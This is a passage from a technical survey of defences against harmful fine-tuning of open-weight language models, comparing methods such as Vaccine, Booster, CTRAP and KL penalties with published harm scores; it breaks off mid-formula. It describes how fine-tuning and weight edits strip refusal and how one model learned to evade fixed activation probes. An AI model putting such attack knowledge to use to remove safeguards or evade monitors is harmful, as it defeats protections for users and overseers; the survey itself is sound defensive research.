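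INSEP, by contrast, resists weight edits but not fine-tuning. In a small test on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. The worst weight edit produced scores of 0.146 and 0.832. After fine-tuning, all seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four scored worse. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark because it did not distinguish between the defences. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a developer about to release weights needs to know that none of the seven gave much protection. DDO's threat model excludes fine-tuning, and Fool's Gold lost much of its effect after fine-tuning.

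*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) provides the sharpest contrast. The researchers took a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal they had already removed and trained it to avoid activations that probes identified as harmful. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers kept updating them during training because the model quickly learned to evade fixed ones. A KL penalty on harmless conversations limited drift from the stripped model. The resulting models rarely refused outright, and tended to reinterpret a harmful request as an innocent one, give a useless answer or produce broken text.

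The researchers then attacked one of these models and the ordinary chat model in two ways. Harm scores run from 0 to 1.

| Llama 3 8B model | Before → after weight edit | Before → after fine-tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Trained against updated probes | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.83 |

The starting scores differ between the columns because the researchers used a newer judge for the fine-tuning test. The fine-tuning took 75 steps on 400 harmless conversations, which a customer adapting the model for honest reasons could easily do. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the ordinary model lost its refusal too, and every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87.

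The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the probe training was a small LoRA correction on top of a model stripped of refusal, and that further training overrode it. The KL penalty would not have prevented this, because its reference model had no refusal to preserve. INSEP is also a LoRA correction, but its base model still has its original safety training, so harmless fine-tuning may do less damage, though nobody has reported testing this.

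## Six defences under continued fine-tuning

Researchers usually test a defence against fine-tuning with an attack of fixed length, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models and ran the same attack for three epochs (full passes through its data). In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness very low on one of the models. A separate benchmark with a wider range of attacks produced similar results. The method that has lasted much longer is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which does not involve anchoring refusal.

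### Two strategies and four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and grouped them by how each is meant to stop the attacker. Twelve are anchoring defences, which aim to keep harmful loss high. The other three (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) are self-destruction defences, which aim to make the model's capability collapse as harmful loss falls.

The survey also sorts the defences by how each one represents the future attacker in its training loss. Every method starts from an alignment loss

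$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is a refusal loss and $L_c$ is the capability loss. The additions follow four templates.

| Template | Loss | Tested in the 72 runs | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | T-Vaccine |
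| Removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | None | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | Booster, CTRAP | TAR |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SDD | SEAM |

In the basin template, the model has to stay aligned under $\delta$, the worst disturbance to its weights or activations within a bounded set $\Delta$. Removal raises the harmful loss $L_h$ and adds a term that strips useful structure from activations on harmful text. Look-ahead computes $\theta'$, the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the defender wants to avoid at those weights. Coupling adds a term that ties any improvement on harmful data to a deterioration on harmless data, without simulating an attacker.

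The capability term is an ordinary loss on harmless prompts in all four cases. No template contains a KL penalty, so the 72 runs test several more elaborate versions of a refusal loss but not the effect of adding a KL penalty.

### Keeping refusal under small disturbances

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, measured how far a model's activations on its alignment data move when someone fine-tunes it. The activations drifted further as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data increased, and the model's answers became more harmful along with the drift. Vaccine therefore trains the model to give safe answers while the trainer pushes its activations in the worst available direction:

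$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a disturbance added to the output of every layer, and $\rho$ limits its total size. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which a disturbance would raise the loss fastest, and the second applies a disturbance of size $\rho$ in that direction and updates the weights. Storing disturbances for all layers takes a lot of GPU memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) proposes T-Vaccine, which disturbs only selected layers.

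VAA starts from the observation that fine-tuning erodes some refusals sooner than others. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, ran a trial attack on an aligned model and labelled an alignment example vulnerable if the model gave a harmful answer to it at any point. Largely the same examples failed when they changed the fine-tuning task or the share of harmful data. VAA then trains on the vulnerable and the robust examples as two groups, with the loss for group $i$

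$$f_i(\theta) = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the group's ordinary loss and $\epsilon_i$ is a small change to the weights in the direction that raises this loss fastest. During training $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under disturbance. A sampler draws more often from whichever group currently has the higher loss.

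The grouping clearly reduced harmful answers in the VAA paper's standard test, where 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. After fine-tuning, 20.0% of the VAA model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 26.4% without the groups and 32.9% after ordinary alignment. VAA's rate rose from 14.6% after one epoch to 20.0% after five, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully prevent the breakdown.

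SAM-unlearning, the third basin method, comes from work on removing knowledge. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wanted to stop a model from regaining hazardous biology knowledge after a little fine-tuning. They applied sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers a loss at the worst point within distance $\rho$ of the current weights. For a forget loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model has lost the unwanted material, this is approximately

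$$\ell_f\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|}\right) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

Training thus favours weights where the forget loss is low and nearly flat. Zloczower and colleagues replaced the biology material with ordinary harmful answers, so their results are for an adaptation of the method that its inventors did not test.

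### Booster's simulated step

Booster tries to make harmful training unproductive. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add to the alignment loss $f$ a penalty on the amount by which one harmful training step would lower the harmful loss $h$:

$$L(\theta) = f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

Dividing the gradient by its length gives the simulated step a fixed length of $\alpha$. For a small step, the bracket is close to $\alpha\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, the step length times the slope. With the default values $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a slope of 2 gives a drop of about 0.2 nats and a penalty of about 1, and halving the slope roughly halves the penalty.

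Each Booster update needs three gradients: one of the alignment loss, one of the harmful loss at the current weights, and one of the harmful loss after the simulated step. Like TAR, Booster treats the simulated displacement as a constant when it differentiates. Alignment takes about three and a half times as long as usual, but the developer runs it only once.

The penalty depends on the slope of the harmful loss, not its height. In the Booster paper's measurements, the defended model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinarily aligned one, but the loss then fell more slowly. By contrast, if SAM-unlearning's forget loss were $-h$, its objective would be $-h$ evaluated after the same kind of step, which rewards a high harmful loss as well as a flat one. The basin and look-ahead templates therefore differ little when the simulated attack is a single step.

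Simulating a single attack step can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a model has one weight, and the harmful loss falls by 0.1 per unit over the first unit of distance from the released weight and by 2 per unit beyond that. A simulated step of 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, so the penalty is 0.05 and the defence looks excellent. An attacker taking steps of the same length reaches the steeper region after ten steps, and each step from then on lowers the loss by 0.2.

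Small gradients do not necessarily keep the attacker on the flat stretch of the harmful loss either. AdamW, the optimiser in both the Booster tests and the 72 runs, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the weights can keep moving at nearly their usual speed while the harmful loss barely changes.

Simulating a longer single step does not solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of harmful answers after an attack rose from 8.3% to 72.4%, compared with 31.8% when no step was simulated. They suggest that a step this large no longer resembles real fine-tuning and may also make training unstable.

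The protection already weakens in their tests with larger attack datasets. The table gives the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. Training always lasted 20 epochs, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps.

| Alignment method | 500 examples | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
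| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

With 250 harmful examples in the data, Vaccine made almost no difference and the Booster model gave harmful answers half the time.

### CTRAP and SDD

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, doubted that a defender could remove harmful ability selectively. They fine-tuned models protected by RepNoise and by another removal method, and after about 400 steps the harmful loss was as low as in an undefended model. Their explanation is that a model capable enough to be useful can also quickly relearn what the defender removed. CTRAP therefore aims to disable the whole model if someone trains it on harmful data:

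$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

CTRAP's collapse loss is the cross-entropy for producing the word "error" at every position of an ordinary conversation. It applies only to the weights after one simulated harmful step, so the released model should still work normally. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a Gemma-2-9B model with CTRAP gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the test prompts, compared with 65.5% for a model with ordinary alignment. With 300 examples the CTRAP figure was 2.5%, so here too the protection weakened as the number of harmful examples grew.

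In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model to answer harmful prompts with good but irrelevant text, using no simulated attack or special loss. A request for help with bullying a child, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. Harmful fine-tuning then lowers the probability of these answers. Since the answers are fluent and informative, they argue, the model's general ability to produce such text should suffer. A variant puts an explicit refusal before the irrelevant answer.

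The argument has a gap, because a model can stop offering a biography in reply to a question about bullying and still write a good one when asked. The theorem proves only that a loss of capability is possible under certain conditions. In the SDD paper's test on Llama-2-7B-chat, MMLU accuracy fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, whereas it rose to 49.1% after harmless fine-tuning. But the comparison omits an undefended model given the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to SDD.

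### The 72 runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of the six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then used LoRA to train each defended model on 9,000 harmful prompts with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Each run lasted three epochs in batches of eight, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way for comparison.

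Each model was tested at 21 points during the attack. Harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, on 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the attack data. The score reflects how useful an answer is for the harmful purpose, so refusals and gibberish both score low. Capability is the average accuracy on small samples of four multiple-choice tests, 600 questions in all.

Harmfulness rose in every defended run, by 0.372 on average, but that count includes increases as small as 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference at that learning rate.

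The outcomes on the other models were more varied. The table gives four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Run | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

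Vaccine on Llama-2 is the worst case for the defender, since the attacker ended up with a model both harmful and more capable than the released one. With CTRAP on Zephyr, the attacked model lost some capability, but far less than in the collapse the method aims for. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA largely failed. The model's final capability was about the level of random guessing, and its harmfulness fell from its peak as the model deteriorated.

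VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general erosion, and it held at all three learning rates. However, it lowered Zephyr's capability score by 24 points, from 0.664, before any attack. The low harmfulness may partly reflect a weaker model that writes less useful answers of every kind. The published scores do not separate that effect from durable refusal, and few developers would accept such a loss in either case.

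The experiment has several limits. Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, not repetitions. All the attacks used the same dataset and objective, and the second and third epochs repeated the same examples. The tests cover six of the fifteen defences and none that follow the removal template. For four of the six, the researchers chose settings partly by accuracy on the questions they later used to measure capability. The results therefore describe these particular versions of the defences, though a developer using the methods would face the same choices.

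### Whether a bounded region explains the erosion

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the limited attacker built into each loss. Basin methods protect the model only against disturbances up to a certain size, and look-ahead methods only along a short simulated attack. Longer training takes the model past those limits, and nothing enforces the defence after release. The Booster results for larger datasets fit this account, as does the finding that PATCHER became more durable when its developers lengthened the simulated attack.

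However, the 72 runs do not test this mechanism directly. The researchers recorded harmfulness and capability, but not how far the weights or activations had moved when the model stopped refusing. One could test it directly by building the same defence with several values of $\rho$ and checking whether it lasts longer when the protected region is larger. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. This could mean that the model left the protected region early, or that the defence gave little protection to begin with.

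This account is plausible for Vaccine and Booster, but SDD and VAA fit it less easily, so the evidence does not support it as a general law. SDD defines no region and simulates no attack, so its failure needs a different explanation, perhaps the gap in its argument. VAA relies on the same kind of bounded disturbance on both Zephyr and Llama-3.1, yet it held on Zephyr and failed on Llama-3.1.

A developer could try to address the lack of enforcement by keeping some control after release. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a partly open release in which users can train most of the weights while the provider protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, because it assumes this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If the weights are fully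 open, an attacker can fine-tune the safety-critical part along with the rest.

### TamperBench

Zloczower and colleagues varied little except the length of the attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine tampering attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

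Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the inventors of the defences, and none resisted every attack. TAR reduced the worst-case score most, by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which extends Representation Rerouting, kept its accuracy and lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, its average harmfulness was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

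Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on three models each, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune, average harmfulness under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For SDD this is strong evidence against the intended mechanism, because the benchmark counts only attacks that leave the model's accuracy largely intact. T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 0.10, yet the attacks still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

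Scores above 0.8 were common in TamperBench, whereas the undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 in the longer attack by Zloczower and colleagues. The two studies used different test prompts, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the 72 runs probably do not represent the worst that a determined attacker could do. TamperBench is also limited because most of its models are small, although preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters worked about as well.

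### What delay is worth

A defence that only slows an attacker down may still be useful. Chen and colleagues argue that SDD makes misuse harder because the attacker has to prepare more harmful data. After outside researchers broke RepNoise and TAR, Huang and colleagues replied in the Booster paper that work on such defences should continue, even if sophisticated attacks can defeat them.

TamperBench offers some support for this view. Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every tuned defence.

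When weights are released, a defence that only delays an attack by some number of steps mostly deters attackers who make little effort, because the extra steps are easy to run. The attack in the 72 runs used a public dataset and took a few thousand LoRA steps on models that fit on a single GPU. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

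Delaying the removal of refusal is more useful in a fine-tuning service, the setting for which Vaccine, VAA, Booster and CTRAP were mainly designed, than on released weights. The provider decides how long training lasts and can screen the data, so an attack may stay within the limits that the defence assumes. Delay also helps users who don't intend to remove refusal. After fine-tuning on only harmless data, 12.4% of the VAA model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 23.1% for an ordinarily aligned model. The failures on released weights do not rule out either use.

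### Withholding knowledge instead of anchoring refusal

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make models that had never learned the dangerous material. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter discards any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, and it removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version uses a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

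The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by Representation Rerouting, with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly undid Representation Rerouting, but it left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

Nothing enforces this protection after release either, so a lack of enforcement cannot by itself explain why the other defences fail. The defences differ in how much the attacker has to supply. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge needed to answer, so a few dozen examples are enough to make it comply, but that many examples cannot teach a whole subject to a model that was never trained on the relevant biology. Ji and colleagues' work on the elasticity of alignment is consistent with this. If fine-tuning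 pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, an ordinary model goes back to answering harmful questions, while a filtered model still lacks the knowledge to answer them.

Filtering pre-training data is limited for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which require no precise facts. They also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering out biology would do little to stop a model from writing threats or abuse once its refusal has been removed. Developers also have to filter the data before pre-training, so filtering cannot protect an existing checkpoint.

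The 10,000 steps are not directly comparable with the 3,375 in the other experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on biology questions, not refusal, and their models had no instruction training. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. It is still unknown how much such data an attacker would need.

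A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding Representation Rerouting largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

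## KL penalties inside a fine-tuning service

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can keep a KL penalty in the loss until the last training step, which a developer who releases weights cannot do. Some researchers spread the penalty over whole answers, and others concentrate it on the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. A whole-answer penalty strong enough to suppress bad behaviour well can also stop the model from learning the customer's task. Concentrated penalties interfered less with learning the task when tested by the researchers who proposed them. However, one of these methods did much worse when other researchers tried it on newer models, and another works mostly because it uses a better reference distribution, while its choice of tokens contributes less.

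### A penalty on the customer's own data

In the simplest version, the provider measures the divergence on the same examples that the customer uploaded:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\ D_{\text{customer}}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta \,\|\, \theta_0;\ D_{\text{customer}})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original aligned model. With LoRA, the provider doesn't need a second copy of it in memory, because switching off the added matrices restores the original.

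*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests this penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broad bad behaviour from narrow data. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. The test doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests, so it bears on refusal only indirectly. It is still useful here because the researchers varied the penalty's strength and also tried the penalty on legitimate tasks.

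They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly bad answers in each of four subjects: code, law, medicine and security. They then asked it general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. The table shows the published results averaged over the four subjects. The last column shows how often the model gave bad answers to new questions from the training subject, which indicates how much of the customer's data it learned.

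| KL weight $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers, general questions | Bad answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Original model, no training | 0.08% | 1.3% |

A KL weight of 0.1 removes about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment and almost half of what the model would have learned. At 0.3, the model learns very little. Kaczér and colleagues count the reduced learning as a drawback, but few providers would want a model to learn bad medical advice, so the legitimate tasks are a better test.

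One of these, OpSwap, consists of algebra exercises in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the exercises in the three altered versions. With a KL weight of 0.1 it solved 0% to 1%, the same as before training.

A short calculation shows how such a small weight can do so much damage. Suppose the reference model gives the customer's desired token a probability of one in a million. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of 0.685. This is a large increase, but if an exercise requires five such tokens, the model gets all five right only 15% of the time. The measured failure is even more complete, perhaps because training ended before the model reached that probability.

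However, the penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. The answers are phrases copied from the text, and the reference model may already assign them a fair probability, whereas OpSwap contradicts what the model learned. In a test with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, larger penalty weights led to lower accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a weight of 0.1 and to 78% with 0.3. With a weight of 1, its accuracy fell to 61%.

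Kaczér and colleagues prefer a method with no penalty. They add 5% of harmless examples to the customer's data, choosing ones that deliberately misaligned models give a much lower probability than the aligned model does. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut broad misalignment by 94% on average, and the model learned the altered algebra as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. However, models trained with the KL penalty gave incoherent answers to at most 2.3% of general questions, compared with 11% to 15% for those trained on the extra examples. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty also left less broad misalignment, 2.8% against 4.5%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

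The KL penalty protects a model only while it is applied during training. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments by Soligo and others in which broad misalignment returned after very little training without the penalty. Anyone who could download the customer's model could run that training.

### Measuring KL on safety prompts

The customer's data is an odd place to protect refusal, since it may contain no harmful requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measure the divergence on 100 harmful prompts that the provider supplies. (Yi also led the work on CTRAP.) Their alignment loss puts the reference model first:

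$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{align}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

At each step the trainer computes one gradient from the customer's data, $g_u$, and one from this loss, $g_a$. If the two point in conflicting directions, meaning that $g_u \cdot g_a < 0$, following the customer's gradient would increase the divergence on safety prompts. The trainer then removes the conflicting part before combining the two:

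$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}\, g_a, \qquad g = g_u' + \rho\, g_a$$

Suppose $g_a = (1, 0)$, $g_u = (-0.5, 2)$ and $\rho = 1$. Their dot product is −0.5, so the trainer changes $g_u$ to $(0, 2)$ and the combined gradient is $(1, 2)$. Adding the original gradients would have given $(0.5, 2)$ and halved the progress on safety. For a small enough step, the customer's part of the update leaves the alignment loss unchanged, though only on the safety prompts in the current batch.

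The gradients conflict only slightly. When all of the customer's data is harmful, their cosine is −0.16, so the projection removes a component 16% as long as the gradient. When a quarter of the data is harmful, the component is 5% as long. These small components can still add up over the thousand steps of a typical run in these tests.

The ablation covers both parts of the method, but not every combination of them. The table gives results for Gemma-3-4B on a sentiment-classification task when 20% of the customer's 1,000 examples are harmful. SafeInstr mixes safe examples into the customer's data.

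| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy | Computation (GB-hours of GPU memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% | 7.3 |
| SafeInstr | 32.7% | 93.8% | not reported |
| Projection with a refusal loss | 11.7% | 93.7% | 14.4 |
| Projection with the KL loss | 4.4% | 93.5% | 27.7 |

With the projection in place, replacing the refusal loss with KL cut the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 4.4% and almost doubled the compute. The gain was much larger when safety data was scarce. With 10 safety prompts and 10% harmful data, the KL version gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the refusal version. This fits the paper's argument that written refusals are a sparser signal than the reference model's full distribution.

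The projection's contribution is harder to judge. Comparing SafeInstr with the third row suggests that the projection removes 21 points, but safe examples make up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's training data, while SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. Some of the difference may come from that extra weight. Yi and colleagues don't report a run that uses the KL loss without the projection, so a plain KL penalty on safety prompts might do nearly as well.

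As the share of harmful training data grew from 5% to 25%, SafeGrad's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.3% to only 4.2%, while SafeInstr's rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. But the harmful training examples, the safety prompts and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, so the result is weak evidence about harmful requests unlike those in the provider's 100 prompts.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

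STAR-DSS is a third way to use KL on whole answers, and it comes with a mathematical bound on harm. The method, from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), relies on a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether text is safe. The guard model scores each of the customer's answers every five tokens, given everything up to that point. With $s_t$ as the score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), the loss is

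$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \big[\, s_t\, L_{\text{CE}}(y_t) + (1 - s_t)\,\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta \,\|\, \theta_0)_t \,\big]$$

The model therefore imitates the safe stretches of an answer and stays close to the reference model on the unsafe ones.

The bound concerns $\text{Harm}(\theta)$, the probability that the model's answer to a prompt is harmful, averaged over a chosen set of prompts:

$$\text{Harm}(\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\theta_0) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}} + \delta$$

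Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence from the reference model on those prompts, and $\delta$ is the guard model's worst-case rate of missing unsafe text. At an average KL of 0.02 nats, the bound allows the rate of harmful answers to rise by 0.2, or 20 more in every 100. At 0.5 nats it allows a rise of 1, which is no limit at all because the rate can't exceed 1.

The divergence in this formula is the sum of the divergences at every token in an answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, a total of 0.02 nats means an average of 0.0001 nats per token, which is a very tight limit for a model being fine-tuned. The proof supports a tighter bound, $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which the paper loosened for tidiness. Under the tighter bound, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows at most 0.1 of extra harm, and at 2 nats the bound no longer limits the harm.

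The guard model's term in the bound is also unnecessary. Before the proof introduces the guard model, it already bounds the total harm using Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions with a given KL divergence can differ in the probability of any event. Without the guard model's term, the bound applies to any fine-tuned model with the same divergence, whatever loss produced it.

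The bound covers only the prompts used to measure the KL. If those are the customer's mathematics problems, it limits only harmful answers to mathematics problems. A mixed set of prompts can also mislead. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts are harmful and the probability of refusing them falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The average divergence is about 0.037 nats, so the bound allows roughly 0.27 of extra harm. The actual increase across all prompts is less than 0.01, well within the bound, even though the model now almost never refuses harmful prompts. Measured on the harmful prompts alone, the divergence is 3.74 nats, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

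The training loss also does not ensure that $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is small. It measures KL on the customer's text, but the bound depends on the divergence on the model's own answers, and the loss drops the penalty wherever the guard model classifies the text as safe. A provider could estimate the divergence in the bound by sampling the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts, but counting the harmful answers in that sample would be simpler.

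The experiments are more useful than the theorem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on only harmful data and tested it on the 330 harmful instructions also used by Qi and colleagues. GPT-4o judged 95% of the answers unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 44% when the provider discarded every example that the guard model flagged, and 28% with STAR-DSS, compared with 25% for the original model. When 5% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics problems, 15% of the answers were unsafe with STAR-DSS, and the model solved slightly more problems than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

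It is unclear how much of this comes from the KL penalty. The researchers tried weights from 0.25 to 2, but not zero, which would have shown the effect of ignoring the unsafe stretches without any KL penalty. A heavier penalty was not always safer, since raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased unsafe answers from 15% to 29%.

### Constraining the first tokens

When a KL penalty covers a whole harmful answer, much of it falls on later tokens, where it does little to preserve refusal. The reference model's refusal is strongest at the opening tokens. Once a harmful answer is under way, the reference model itself often favours continuing, so pulling the trained model towards it offers little resistance. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama-2 chat model went on to produce harmful content 51.5% of the time.

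Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and tried two remedies in 2024. One was to deepen the chat model's alignment before customers fine-tuned it, by training it to refuse even after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With ten such tokens supplied, its rate of harmful answers dropped to 2.9%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusal, though often less completely than in the original model.

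The other remedy constrains the customer's training, most strongly at the opening tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

There is no separate KL term, although Qi and colleagues derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at each token. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

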